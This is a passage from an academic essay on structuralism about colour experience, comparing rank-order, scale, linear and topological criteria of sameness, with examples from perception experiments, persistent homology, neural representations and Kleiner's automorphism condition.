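For $\alpha = 0.01$, which requires at least 51 items, the limit is 16% of the length of the line. For $\alpha = 0.001$, which requires at least 501, it is 2.3%. Actual errors may be much smaller. In three dimensions, Arias-Castro's result for comparisons of pairs implies that the possible error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap between items. Halving every gap requires about eight times as many colours. An experiment with eight colours, such as Brouwer and Heeger's, is therefore far from meeting the conditions under which order determines distance.

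### Spaces in which the criteria still differ

The rank order of differences between hues doesn't fix their ratios, even for a complete set of hues. If hues form a circle, the difference between two of them might correspond to the distance around the circle or to the straight line across it. Both measures rank all pairs of hues in the same order. But opposite hues are twice as different as hues a quarter-circle apart by the first measure, and only 1.41 times as different by the second. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that comparisons of triples fix the positions of points on a circle or sphere, up to rotation and reflection, as the number of points grows without limit. So rank order can determine where each hue lies on the circle without determining how different any two hues are.

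A difference in the number of dimensions has a similar effect, which matters for comparisons with machines. One network might represent 100 shades of grey with a single unit, whose activity is 1 for the darkest shade, 2 for the next, and so on. A second network might have 100 units and turn on one more for each lighter shade. The distance between shades $i$ and $j$ is $|i-j|$ in the first network and $\sqrt{|i-j|}$ in the second. The distances have the same rank order in both networks, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But the largest distance is 99 times the smallest in the first network and about 10 times in the second. Adding more shades doesn't bring these ratios closer, because each new shade also adds a dimension to the second network. Kleindessner and Luxburg's theorem doesn't apply, since it requires both arrangements to lie in spaces with the same number of dimensions.

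By the rank-order criterion, these two networks have the same structure. Functionalists should welcome this result, because a later layer that adds up the activity of the 100 units receives the same signal as it would from the single unit. But the first network's greys lie on a straight line, while the second network's need 99 dimensions, so a structuralist who adopts the criterion cannot simply say that colour experience has three dimensions. They must instead claim that three is the smallest number of dimensions in which points can match the rank order. *Geometry of Similarity Comparisons* (2020) proves that if a space has one of the standard geometries (spherical, saddle-shaped or flat), comparisons of similarities constrain both which one it has and its number of dimensions.

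### Order and additivity

Measurement theory obtains ratios without assuming that the items lie in a Euclidean space. *Distance and Dissimilarity*, Blumson's study of this approach, first shows how little order implies without further conditions. For any finite set of items and any consistent order of their dissimilarities, we can give every pair of different items a number between 1 and 2 that fits the order, and these numbers will always be legitimate distances. The only demanding rule is the triangle inequality, which says that going from $a$ to $c$ by way of $b$ is never shorter than going directly. It holds because any two of these numbers add up to at least 2, and none of them is greater than 2.

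Ratios require a notion of betweenness, which measurement theorists define by order alone. Suppose a journey from $d$ to $f$ covers at least as great a dissimilarity as the journey from $a$ to $c$, and its first stage, from $d$ to $e$, is no greater than the stage from $a$ to $b$. If $b$ lies on the shortest route from $a$ to $c$, the remaining stage from $e$ to $f$ must be at least as great as the stage from $b$ to $c$. The item $b$ is between $a$ and $c$ when this holds for every choice of $d$, $e$ and $f$, and also with $a$ and $c$ exchanged. (The full definition adds that the last difference must be strictly greater if either of the others is.)

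An order is segmentally additive if it meets two further conditions. Segmental solvability requires that if $a$ and $b$ are at least as dissimilar as $c$ and $d$, some item $e$ between $a$ and $b$ is exactly as dissimilar to $a$ as $c$ is to $d$. The Archimedean condition requires that we can get from any item to any other in a finite number of steps, each no larger than a given difference, however small that difference is. Together, these conditions let us measure a large dissimilarity by counting equal small ones within it, so they yield a ratio scale.

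Betweenness can be misleading when there are few items. If there are only three, with $a$ and $b$ as dissimilar as $b$ and $c$, and $a$ and $c$ more dissimilar than either pair, the definition places $b$ between $a$ and $c$. An additive scale must then make the largest dissimilarity exactly twice each of the others. But the three items could also be the corners of a triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.5. A fourth item at the midpoint of the long side would show that $b$ does not lie on the line between $a$ and $c$.

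Blumson's dilemma is that actual things fail the first condition and possible things fail the second. One reply is to add only the possible things needed to fill the gaps. Blumson objects that, whereas physical distance has a ratio scale whatever exists, dissimilarity would then have one only by luck, because something infinitely different from the rest, such as an infinite library, might have existed.

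The dilemma is less serious for colour. Structuralists define an experience by its place among all possible colour experiences, so they can use possible shades to fill gaps. No two colours are infinitely different. If there is a smallest difference between shades, the two conditions imply that every dissimilarity is a whole number of these smallest differences, much like Rosenthal's count of just noticeable steps. A structuralist can also say that only colours matter here, so it is not a problem if libraries are different. It is still uncertain whether the order of people's colour judgments fits distances that add up.

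### Do colour differences add up?

Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, found that a large difference between two greys looks smaller than the sum of the small differences it contains, an effect known as diminishing returns. Stark and colleagues later found the same effect in colours. Scientists since Riemann and Helmholtz had assumed that the difference between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them, found by adding up small steps. To test this, Bujack and colleagues showed people recruited online three greys in a row and asked which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. Each of the 320 triads received between 200 and 350 responses, and no participant saw more than 70 triads. The outer greys differed from the middle one by up to 30 points on the standard lightness scale, which runs from 0 for black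 to 100 for white.

Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, explain how such answers can reveal diminishing returns. Take a middle grey of 50. In one triad the outer greys differ from it by 5 and 7.5, in another by 25 and 27.5. The second difference is larger by 2.5 in both triads. If differences add up and the lightness scale is even, people should pick the larger one equally often. If large differences shrink, they should make more mistakes in the second triad. The model gives the probability of picking the first outer grey as

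$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(d_1)-f(d_2)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two differences on an additive scale, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The function $f$ is a straight line if differences add up, and it flattens out if there are diminishing returns. Since the lightness scale may not be even, the researchers also estimated the spacing of the greys from the data. The model with a curved $f$ predicted people's answers better than one that allowed only uneven spacing.

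In *Proximity matters*, a commentary on the experiment, the vision scientist David Brainard calls this test compelling but raises two doubts. Bujack and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys. They also pooled everyone's answers, so the group might show diminishing returns even if no single person does.

In *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 34 people and a calibrated screen. Across triads, the proportions of choices correlated at 0.93 with those from the online study. A model with uneven spacing predicted 65.1% of individual answers, and adding a curved $f$ raised this only to 66.4%, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.061$). The fitted curve had the same shape as before, but most of the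 evidence that $f$ is curved comes from the much larger online sample.

A more basic problem with using these results against an additive scale is that the shape of $f$ affects how often people make mistakes but not which difference is larger. Since $f$ always increases, $f(d_1)$ is greater than $f(d_2)$ exactly when $d_1$ is greater than $d_2$. The evidence for diminishing returns on a single line therefore comes from the frequency of mistakes, and it depends on the assumption that $\sigma$ is the same for small and large differences. If judgments of large differences were noisier, people would make more mistakes about them even if differences added up perfectly. Someone who believes that similarity consists only of order can accept all the data and deny that they show anything about ratios.

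If the order is segmentally additive to begin with, a single function $f$ for the whole of colour space would leave it so. Los Alamos National Laboratory quoted Bujack in 2022 as suggesting such a function, one that "pulls long distances in". The 2025 study by Stark and colleagues is evidence against a single function, because the correction they fitted to one coloured line worked less well on the other.

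If $f$ varies from place to place, the order can fail to fit any additive scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one small step looks equally large on both lines, but that a difference of $d$ steps looks as large as $d^{0.9}$ on the first line and $d^{0.7}$ on the second. Eight steps on the first line then look like 6.5, and ten steps on the second like 5.0. An additive scale has to make the ten steps larger, because all the small steps are equal, but people would judge the eight steps larger. Noise could not explain this failure of order. Stark and colleagues' participants never compared a difference on one line with a difference on the other, so the experiment that would settle the matter has yet to be done.

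Direct tests of midpoints would also help, since midpoints allow order to fix ratios. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people do not always find a colour equally similar to two others when it is equally far from both in a Euclidean colour space. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, asked people to set the midpoints between pairs of colours. They then checked whether the settings were consistent with a geometry that obeys Varignon's theorem, which says that the midpoints of the four sides of any flat quadrilateral form a parallelogram. The result depended on the mental representation people used to judge similarity. If one person can judge the same colours in two ways and get two geometries, there may be no single order for the theorems to apply to.

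### Same order, different ratios

The theorems show that order fixes the ratios of distances if distances add up along paths but, as Le Gouic makes explicit, they do not show that distances add up. If $d$ is a set of distances and $l$ is an increasing function that shrinks large distances relative to small ones, such as a square root, then $l(d)$ is also a set of distances with the same order. If the space is geodesic under $d$, it stays geodesic under $l(d)$ only when $l$ multiplies by a constant, so requiring additivity excludes every other $l$. Without that requirement, order is compatible with infinitely many sets of ratios, however densely the colours fill the space.

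Suppose that Ann's colour differences add up, and that each of Ben's is the square root of hers. They rank all colour differences in the same order. They also agree about which colours lie on the shortest path between two others, if both find it by adding up ever smaller equal steps. But a difference that is four times another for Ann is only twice the other for Ben. Their experiences therefore have the same structure by the rank-order criterion but not by the scale criterion. A scientist who assumed additivity would recover Ann's ratios from Ben's judgments, and so get Ben's ratios wrong.

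A structuralist can treat this case in two ways. If dissimilarity consists only of comparisons, Ann and Ben do not differ, and Ben's "square roots" are just another way of writing the same facts. The rank-order criterion is then the right one, and additive distances are a convenient notation when they exist. If felt differences have ratios of their own, the scale criterion is right, but similarity comparisons cannot show what those ratios are. Evidence for these ratios would have to come from elsewhere, such as how often people confuse two differences, and how to interpret it would depend on how noise varies.

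The theorems narrow this choice more for people comparing brains and machines than for those comparing theories of similarity. If researchers have independent reasons to think that two structures are both Euclidean and have the same small number of dimensions, testing more colours makes the rank-order criterion almost as demanding as the scale criterion. If one of the structures is a network with thousands of units, the two can agree perfectly in rank order and still have very different ratios, as in the network that represents greys like a thermometer.

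## Topological sameness

The network that represents greys like a thermometer and the network with a single unit both turn the greys into something like a line. If the thermometer network's 100 units switch on gradually as a shade gets lighter, their activity traces an unbroken path from the darkest grey to the lightest. The path turns a corner at every shade, but it never branches or meets itself, and it is one-dimensional even though it lies in a 100-dimensional space. This makes the two structures the same by the topological criterion.

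The criterion requires a continuous mapping with a continuous inverse. A mapping is continuous if a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the result. People often picture such a mapping as stretching and bending a piece of rubber without tearing it or gluing parts together. This can change sizes, distances and angles, and can make straight lines crooked, but it can't change the number of separate pieces, holes or dimensions.

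Colours can form three different shapes. Greys ordered by brightness form a line, hues of equal lightness and saturation form a circle, and all colours together form a solid. Removing one point can divide the line, but dividing the circle takes two, and removing any finite number of points leaves the solid connected. So the three have different structures even by this criterion.

Colour experience can also differ topologically between people. People who lack one of the three kinds of cone in the eye can match any light with two primaries instead of three. If their colour experience therefore has only two dimensions, it is topologically different from that of people with all three kinds. People with a milder colour deficiency still need three primaries, so their colour space has the usual topology, even though reds and greens look more alike to them.

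Some of this criterion's results are harder to accept. A person who saw only colours barely different from grey would have a small solid of colours without holes, which is topologically the same as the full one. But if someone lost only the greys and the colours nearest to them, a hole would run through the solid from black to white, making it topologically different.

### What topology is supposed to explain

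Most topological theories of experience are about how the parts of a single experience relate to one another. A topology on a set is a collection of its subsets, called closed sets, that includes the whole set, the empty set, the overlap of any number of its members, and the union of any finite number of them. These rules are easy to satisfy. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) point out in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* that any set of experienced qualities satisfies them if every subset counts as closed, or if the only closed sets are some group of qualities, all the remaining qualities, the whole set and the empty set. The two topologies are incompatible, so something in experience has to determine which one applies.

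Kleiner and Ludwig use the unity of consciousness to find a topology that belongs to experience itself. The philosophers Tim Bayne and David Chalmers hold that a person who has several experiences at once also has a further experience that includes them all. This can't apply to every group of experiences, because each further experience would form new groups with the old ones, without end. Kleiner and Ludwig therefore apply it only to groups that the person experiences as unified. In vision, they argue, the positions that make up a region are unified in this way, and regions appear to obey the rules for closed sets, which would give the visual field such a topology.

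That argument needs infinitely many positions. If the visual field has only finitely many, and each position counts as a region by itself, the rule about unions makes every set of positions a region. This is the discrete topology, which any set can have.

Kleiner and Ludwig credit Robert Prentner with conjecturing in 2019 that topology and unity are linked. Prentner wanted to explain how an experience can divide into objects that still belong to one whole, and tried to build the topology from a relation of overlap between mental objects. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), Kleiner sets out the construction and notes that it yields only a weaker structure, a pretopology. A full topology is hard to get because overlap is not transitive. For example, $a$ may overlap $b$ and $b$ may overlap $c$ when $a$ does not overlap $c$. Adding to $a$ everything that overlaps it then gives $a$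 and $b$, and repeating the step adds $c$. In a topology, the corresponding operation adds nothing the second time.

The neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry made a related conjecture in *The topological space of subjective experience* (2022), and Kleiner and Ludwig present their topology of visual regions as much like the one she had in mind. What topology would explain, on this view, is how the visual content of an experience is organised. Integrated information theorists have a similar aim. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, try to explain why visual space feels extended. Their answer is that it consists of countless spots, large and small, which connect with, fuse with and include one another. (Topology has other uses in the study of consciousness too. QRI's *The View From My Topological Pocket* uses it to explain what separates one conscious subject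 from another.)

Even if all of this is right, it gives little support to the topological criterion as a rule about quality spaces, because a topology of the visual field leaves out what the colours in it are like. A scene and its photographic negative, for example, divide into the same regions, with the same connections and inclusions, but seeing one is very different from seeing the other.

*Qualia as physical measurements* (Resende, 2022) comes closer to what a structuralist needs. The points of its space are the experienced qualities themselves, and the open sets (the complements of closed sets) are concepts, in a sense taken from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. The concept "reddish", for example, might correspond to the set of all reddish qualities. Resende requires the space to be "sober", which means that one can reconstruct its points from how its open sets include and overlap one another.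 A structuralist should like this condition, because the relations among the concepts then determine which qualities there are. But Resende also adds algebraic structure to represent the experience of time and logical abstraction, so the theory does not rely on topology alone.

### People differ in their distances

Variation between people provides a better argument for the criterion. Under the stricter criteria, holists had to choose between exact sameness, which nobody achieves, and approximate sameness, which is not transitive. Topological sameness avoids this choice because it is exact and transitive, yet allows distances to vary by any amount. If we treat greys as continuous, the 51 people whose number of just noticeable steps between black and white ranges from 50 to 100 all have an unbroken line of greys, so they share one structure. We don't need to set a limit on how much their distances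 can differ.

The criterion can also explain why there are separate senses. A series of small steps can lead from any colour to any other, but not from a colour to a sound. Colours and sounds therefore form separate pieces of the space of experiences, whatever the distances within each piece.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) make a related argument about brains and artificial networks in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*. Once a brain can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their activity patterns further apart brings no benefit, so large distances may vary from person to person for no particular reason. The paper compares a representation to a storage room where related things have to be near each other, and where only one direction leads towards a given shelf but many lead away from it, especially when the space has many dimensions. Very small distances are also unreliable,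 because measurement noise can easily swamp them. If brain areas in two people do the same job, we would expect the same stimuli to be neighbours in both, even if the exact distances differ.

But even a criterion that ignores some large changes in distance may count two structures as different because of a tiny one. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate this with 40 imaginary stimuli whose activity patterns lie along a figure of eight. Because the curve crosses itself, it has two holes. If the two strands at the crossing move slightly apart, so that one passes over the other, only one hole remains, so the topology changes even though the distances hardly do. Bending the whole figure changes many distances a great deal without changing the topology. A holist structuralist who accepts the topological criterion would have to say that the slight separation changes what all 40 experiences are like,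 while the bending changes none of them. So the criterion removes the problem of individual variation only where people's spaces don't come close to touching themselves or tearing.

### From points to neighbourhoods

Applying the criterion to data raises a further problem, since distances alone make any two finite sets of the same size topologically the same. A finite set can have a richer topology if it is built from something other than distance. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues, for example, use the way some aspects of an experience include others, as seeing a coloured shape includes seeing its colour. But this doesn't work for a quality space, because red does not include orange or the reverse. Researchers instead have to add a rule for which points count as neighbours.

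One rule links every pair of items closer than some threshold. Another links each item to its $k$ nearest neighbours, for a $k$ the researcher chooses. Either rule produces a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The second rule works even when items are dense in one part of the space and sparse in another, but it also links an isolated item to others, however far away they are. Researchers also use nearest neighbours to compare trained networks, by checking how many each item has in common across the networks.

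Neither rule is purely topological. In the copy of the four shades stretched fourfold, the nearest neighbour of $A$ is $C$ instead of $B$, so with $k=1$ the copy and the original have different graphs, although a continuous mapping carries one plane onto the other. The second rule depends on the order of the distances from each item. The first also depends on the order of distances if its threshold is a percentile, such as the closest 10% of pairs. Two structures with the same rank order then always have the same graph. In practice, a comparison of neighbour graphs uses part of the rank order.

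### Finding a hole

Persistent homology finds holes in data without relying on a single threshold. The threshold starts at zero and rises gradually, and each pair of items is linked when it reaches the distance between them. Whenever three items are all linked to one another, the method fills in the triangle between them, and it does the same with larger groups. A hole is a loop of links that the filled triangles don't cover. The method records the threshold at which each hole appears and the threshold at which triangles cover it. A hole that lasts over a wide range of thresholds probably reflects the shape of the space, while one that disappears quickly may be an accident of which items the experimenter chose.

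Suppose an experimenter tests eight hues evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The distance between hues is 0.77 for neighbours, 1.41 for hues two steps apart, 1.85 for hues three steps apart, and 2 for opposite hues. A second experimenter tests the same hues but leaves one out, say purple. The table shows what each would find at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Eight hues | Seven hues |
|---|---|---|
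| 0.5 | eight separate points | seven separate points |
| 1.0 | a ring with a hole | a line |
| 1.5 | a ring with a hole | a ring with a hole |
| 1.9 | no hole | no hole |

At a threshold of 1.0, the second experimenter would conclude that hues form a line, as wavelengths do. At 1.5, links two steps long close the gap. At 1.9, links three steps long allow triangles that stretch across the middle and cover the hole. With a single threshold, the conclusion about whether hue is a circle depends on a number that nobody has measured. Persistent homology instead gives the full range of thresholds at which the hole exists, which is 0.77 to 1.85 with all eight hues and 1.41 to 1.85 with seven.

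These ranges support the argument about noise. Suppose measurement errors change each distance by at most $\delta$. Any pair linked at one threshold is still linked in the noisy data if the threshold rises by $\delta$, so a hole that lasts over a range wider than $2\delta$ must still appear. With eight hues the range is 1.08, so the hole survives any errors smaller than 0.54, which is most of the distance between neighbouring hues. With seven hues it is certain to survive only errors smaller than about 0.22.

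However, persistent homology doesn't use the names of the items, so a network that placed red next to green and orange on the opposite side would pass the test as long as its hues formed a ring. It also doesn't detect dimension. Neither a line nor a solid has holes, so the method gives the same answer for greys as for all colours together.

This second limitation also affects the more ambitious theory in *Topological Model of Neural Information Networks*. Some neurons respond whenever an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. If each of these parts has a simple enough shape, the pattern of overlaps between them determines the shape of the surroundings up to homotopy type. The paper proposes to understand the experience of qualities in similar terms. But spaces can have the same homotopy type without being topologically the same, because a solid can be shrunk to a single point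 without changing its homotopy type. By that standard, the solid of all colours has the same structure as a single colour. No structuralist about colour could accept this, since a single colour on its own has no relations to other colours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte describe a study that applied these methods to grid cells, neurons involved in navigation, and found that their combined activity has the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Webb and Miolane (2026), in *The Geometry of Consciousness*, discuss a torus in recordings of neurons and the same shape in an artificial network trained on the same task. A shared torus is the kind of match the topological criterion requires. However, neither torus would match the way people experience the space around them. Someone walking in a straight line across a field does not seem to return repeatedly to the starting point, as a point moving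 around a torus can. If the neural basis of an experience has to share its topology, the grid cells in that study can't be the whole basis of spatial experience.

### Identifying brain regions and network layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether neighbourhoods carry enough information to tell one brain region from another. Their method, topological representational similarity analysis, starts from the usual dissimilarity matrix for a region and replaces each distance $d$ with

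$$GT_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d\le l,\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l<d<u,\\[6pt] 1 & \text{if } d\ge u.\end{cases}$$

Pairs closer than $l$ count as in the same place, and pairs further apart than $u$ count as equally far apart. If $l$ is zero and $u$ is the largest distance, the distances in the matrix keep their proportions. If the two thresholds nearly coincide, only a neighbour graph remains. Lin and Kriegeskorte first converted the distances in each matrix to ranks and set the thresholds as percentiles, to compare regions whose distances had no common unit.

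The researchers used brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 coloured pictures of faces, objects and places. The scans covered eight visual regions, from V1 to the front of the temporal lobe. The researchers compared the matrix for each region in one person with the other 23 people's average matrix for each of the eight regions, and chose the region with the closest average. They did this with five groups of ten random threshold settings. One group kept most of the distance information, while another reduced the matrix almost to a neighbour graph.

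Summaries that emphasised topology identified regions about as well as those that emphasised distance, with no significant difference ($p = 0.434$). The best single setting was $l=0.40$ and $u=0.65$, which gives the closest 40% of pairs one value and the most distant 35% another. Only about 470 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 pictures keep graded distances. Much of the information in a dissimilarity matrix therefore seems unnecessary for identifying a region, although with 24 people the test could have missed a modest difference.

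The result supports topology less than it first appears to. A rule that counts about half of all pairs as neighbours describes broad groups of pictures, whereas topology in the mathematical sense concerns arbitrarily small neighbourhoods. The settings closest to that sense had both thresholds low and recorded only whether two pictures were very close. They did significantly worse than the settings that emphasised distance ($p = 0.005$), those that emphasised topology at a coarser scale ($p = 0.005$) and those in between ($p = 0.045$).

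A second test used ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random starting point. The researchers showed each copy the same 62 pictures, added random noise to the dissimilarities, and tried to identify each layer from its counterparts in the other nine copies. With little noise, topology and distance again did about equally well. When the standard deviation of the noise was 0.2 or more, the summaries that emphasised distance did better, which is the opposite of what the argument from noise predicts. This is probably because noise can push a pair of pictures across a threshold and reverse its entry completely, while a full matrix still contains many other distances that the noise has only blurred. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological summaries should not generally replace distances, but recommend using them to test hypotheses about topology itself,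 such as whether a brain area represents the orientations of lines as a circle.

They also warn that topological summaries can depend more heavily on the choice of stimuli than distances do. The shortest path through a graph between two pictures may run through a third, so leaving out the third changes the result for the other two. Leaving out purple likewise changes the result for the other hues.

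### Loudness and brightness

The main objection to the topological criterion is that it counts too many structures as the same. Suppose loudness runs along a line from barely audible to painfully loud, and brightness along another from the dimmest light to a dazzling one. A continuous mapping can pair every loudness with a brightness, so the two lines have the same structure by this criterion. A structuralist who uses it must then say that corresponding points are alike in character, and that a loud noise is like a bright light in every respect that loudness and brightness contribute to experience. The lines would differ topologically only if one had an end that the other lacked, for example if there were a quietest sound but no dimmest light.

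Other criteria don't completely avoid this problem. If differences add up along each line, one line is an enlarged copy of the other, so loudness and brightness are the same by the scale criterion too. They would be the same even by the isometry criterion if each had the same number of just noticeable steps. The example therefore counts against any structuralist who takes a single scale of intensity to be a complete structure.

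Circles make a better case against topology in particular. A line on a page looks the same after half a turn, so orientations form a circle, as hues do. Lin and Kriegeskorte note that a brain may represent orientations near the vertical and horizontal more precisely than others, and that topology doesn't capture this. Such uneven spacing would normally give orientations and hues different structures under the scale criterion, but their topological structure is the same however they are spaced. The solid of colours also has the same topological structure as the positions inside a room, and mappings that preserve the solid's topology can exchange almost any two colours. Topological structure therefore doesn't include the fact that red is more like orange than like green.

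Defenders can reply that a shared topology is necessary for sameness but not sufficient. This is a reasonable position, and for continuous spaces, structuralists who prefer isometry, the scale criterion or the linear criterion can accept it, because sameness under any of those implies topological sameness. A machine whose hues formed a line would not match human hue experience under any of these criteria. The reply is weaker with finite data, since the neighbour graphs of two linearly equivalent structures may differ. A mismatch between graphs based on percentiles or nearest neighbours rules out sameness of rank order, and therefore sameness up to scale, but not linear sameness.

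Another reply is that topology is one layer of a richer structure. Kleiner treats the felt continuity of colours as one such layer, alongside relations of mixture and distance, and also allows belonging to a sense, such as hearing or sight, to count as a relation. Loudness and brightness then differ because loudness belongs with pitch, while brightness belongs with hue. A structuralist can get a similar result without a special relation for the senses by considering where the lines of loudness and brightness lie within experience as a whole. Brightness is one direction in a solid of colours that narrows towards black and white, whereas loudness varies together with pitch and timbre.

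That works for human beings, who have other experiences to which the two lines are related. It doesn't work for a creature that experiences only loudness and another only brightness, or for a machine with a single graded signal and no other experiences. If each has one unbroken line with two ends, no other relations distinguish them, and a structuralist who accepts the topological criterion has to say that their experiences are the same.

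## Whether structure can still tell one quality from another

An evenly spaced line of loudnesses can be mapped onto itself in two ways that preserve every distance. One leaves every loudness where it is, and the other reverses the line, pairing the faintest sound with the loudest. The faintest and loudest sounds therefore occupy the same place in the structure, even by the isometry criterion. A structuralist who considers only this line has to say that these two sounds are alike in character, although they differ more than any other pair on it.

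Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, turns this problem into a formal condition. An automorphism is a mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves its relations. Every structure has at least one, the identity, which leaves every item where it is. Any other automorphism puts some item in the place of a different one, but structuralism requires each quality to have its own place. Kleiner concludes that structuralism about a set of qualities is true only if their structure has no automorphism except the identity. Many familiar spaces fail this test, including the Euclidean plane, since rotating or shifting it maps it onto itself.

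### What an automorphism has to preserve

Whether a structure passes depends on the criterion of sameness. Kleiner treats a metric space as having two sets of items, the points and the real numbers, with a function $d$ that gives a number for every pair of points. An automorphism can therefore move the numbers as well as the points. If $\varphi$ maps the points and $\psi$ maps the numbers, the mapping preserves the distance function when

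$$d(\varphi(x),\varphi(y))=\psi(d(x,y)) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

If $\psi$ must preserve the addition and multiplication of the numbers, it has to leave every number unchanged, and $\varphi$ is an isometry. If $\psi$ must preserve only their order and addition, it may multiply them all by the same positive number, which gives the scale criterion. If it must preserve only their order, the result is the rank-order criterion. Kleiner's definition lists only the distance function itself, so read literally it requires only that equal distances stay equal. The linear criterion replaces the distance function with weighted averages of positions, and the topological criterion replaces it with continuity.

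Kleiner's condition therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a criterion. The four shades $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ from the earlier table show this. Their six distances are all different, so the identity is their only automorphism under the isometry, scale and rank-order criteria. It is also their only linear automorphism, because no other rearrangement of the letters keeps the earlier equation $D = -3.5A + 3B + 1.5C$ true. Under the topological criterion, however, all 24 rearrangements are automorphisms.

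### An ellipsoid of colours

A solid shows the differences better than four points. Imagine a colour space shaped like an ellipsoid with three unequal axes and filled with every shade inside it. Mid-grey is at the centre. White and black lie at the ends of the longest axis, 3 units from the centre. Red and a blue-green lie at the ends of the middle axis, 2 units out, and yellow and blue at the ends of the shortest, 1 unit out. With $x$ measured towards white, $y$ towards red and $z$ towards yellow, the solid contains the points for which

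$$\frac{x^2}{9}+\frac{y^2}{4}+z^2\le 1.$$

Put green on the surface between blue-green and yellow, at $(0,-\sqrt3,\tfrac12)$, about 1.8 units from mid-grey.

White and black are further apart than any other two colours, so an isometry of the solid onto itself must leave them in place or exchange them. The colours equally far from white and black form an ellipse through the middle of the solid. Red and blue-green are the furthest pair in this ellipse, so an isometry must also leave them in place or exchange them. The colours in the ellipse that are equally far from red and blue-green form the solid's shortest axis. Yellow and blue lie at its ends, so they too must stay in place or be exchanged. These three choices give $2\times2\times2=8$ combinations, and each is possible because changing the sign of any coordinate preserves all distances. There are no other isometries, because a colour's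 distances from these six colours fix its position.

Most colours can therefore change places with seven others. The colour $(1,1,\tfrac12)$, for example, can change places with any colour whose coordinates differ from its own only in sign. Red can change places only with blue-green, and mid-grey can't change places with any other colour. So the ellipsoid fails Kleiner's condition even under the strictest criterion. But red and green can't change places, because they lie at different distances from mid-grey, which always stays where it is.

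The scale criterion adds no automorphisms. Multiplying every distance by $r$ would turn the greatest distance, 6, into $6r$. But an automorphism maps the solid onto itself, so the greatest distance must still be 6, and $r=1$. This argument works for any bounded space, but an unbounded one, such as the whole plane, can be mapped onto an enlarged copy of itself.

Rank order adds no automorphisms either. The ellipsoid contains the straight line between any two of its colours, so the theorem that order fixes distances up to scale applies, and the scale is fixed, as just shown. For a finite sample of colours, the reason is simpler. A mapping of the sample onto itself that keeps the order of the distances must send the closest pair to the closest pair, the next closest to the next closest, and so on, with tied pairs exchanged only among themselves. Each pair therefore goes to a pair with the same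 distance, so any finite set of colours has the same automorphisms under the isometry, scale and rank-order criteria. Only infinite sets with gaps can have different automorphisms under these criteria.

The linear criterion adds infinitely many. Shrink the longest axis to a third and the middle one to a half, and the ellipsoid becomes a ball. Turn the ball through any angle about any line through its centre, then stretch the axes back. The whole operation is an invertible linear map of the ellipsoid onto itself. Since a turn can carry any point on a ball's surface to any other, all the colours on the surface of the ellipsoid are interchangeable, and red can even change places with white. One such map, built from a reflection of the ball instead of a turn, is

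$$(x,y,z)\mapsto\left(x,\;-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}y+z,\;\tfrac14 y+\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}z\right).$$

It swaps red, $(0,2,0)$, with green and leaves white, black and every grey where they are. Linear maps all correspond to turns or reflections of the ball, so they preserve how far a colour lies from mid-grey, as a fraction of the distance to the surface. For example, a pale red halfway out can't change places with a vivid green.

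Under the topological criterion, any colour inside the ellipsoidal colour solid can change places with any other interior colour. To exchange a pale red and a pale green, for example, we can surround the line between them with a thin region that lies wholly inside the solid, and squash this region lengthwise into a ball. We then rotate the core of the ball by half a turn, which exchanges the two colours, rotate the layers further out by smaller and smaller amounts, and leave the outermost layer still. Finally, we stretch the ball back into its original shape. The resulting map is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and moves nothing outside the region. The same method works for any two interior colours, including mid-grey. Surface colours can change places only with other surface colours.

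| Criterion | Automorphisms of the ellipsoid | Colours that can take red's place | Colours that can take mid-grey's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometry, scale or rank order | 8 | blue-green | none |
| Linear | infinitely many | all others on the surface | none |
| Topological | infinitely many | all others on the surface | all others inside |

Within one person's colour space, isometry, scale and rank order therefore distinguish the same qualities, provided the space is densely filled or the set of colours is finite. The choice among them matters only when we compare one space with another. The advantage of the rank-order criterion is that it allows people with different distances to count as alike and still separates every pair of qualities that exact distances would separate. The linear and topological criteria also allow different distances, but they may no longer distinguish red from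 green in either person.

### Irregular colour spaces

Real colour space is not an ellipsoid, and structuralists have relied heavily on its irregularity. Lyre accepts that a perfectly round colour circle would have automorphisms, but replies that people can discriminate more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and that red can become more saturated than yellow. These two facts don't rule out every automorphism, because both hold in the ellipsoid, where the red axis is twice as long as the yellow one and red can still change places with blue-green. Paßler and Doerig mention that blues can appear darker than yellows. This rules out exchanging only yellow and blue, but they might still be exchangeable if white and black are exchanged too.

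Enough irregularities together would leave the identity as the only symmetry. Kleiner notes that CIELAB, a standard colour space meant to approximate how different two colours look, is highly uneven and may have fewer symmetries than people expect. The eight isometries of the ellipsoid therefore probably don't carry over to real colour space, but the agreement among the isometry, scale and rank-order criteria does. For a finite set of colours, this agreement holds whatever the shape of the space and whether or not differences add up. If large differences shrink by the same formula everywhere, it also holds for a densely filled solid, because a mapping that preserves the original distances also preserves the shrunken ones.

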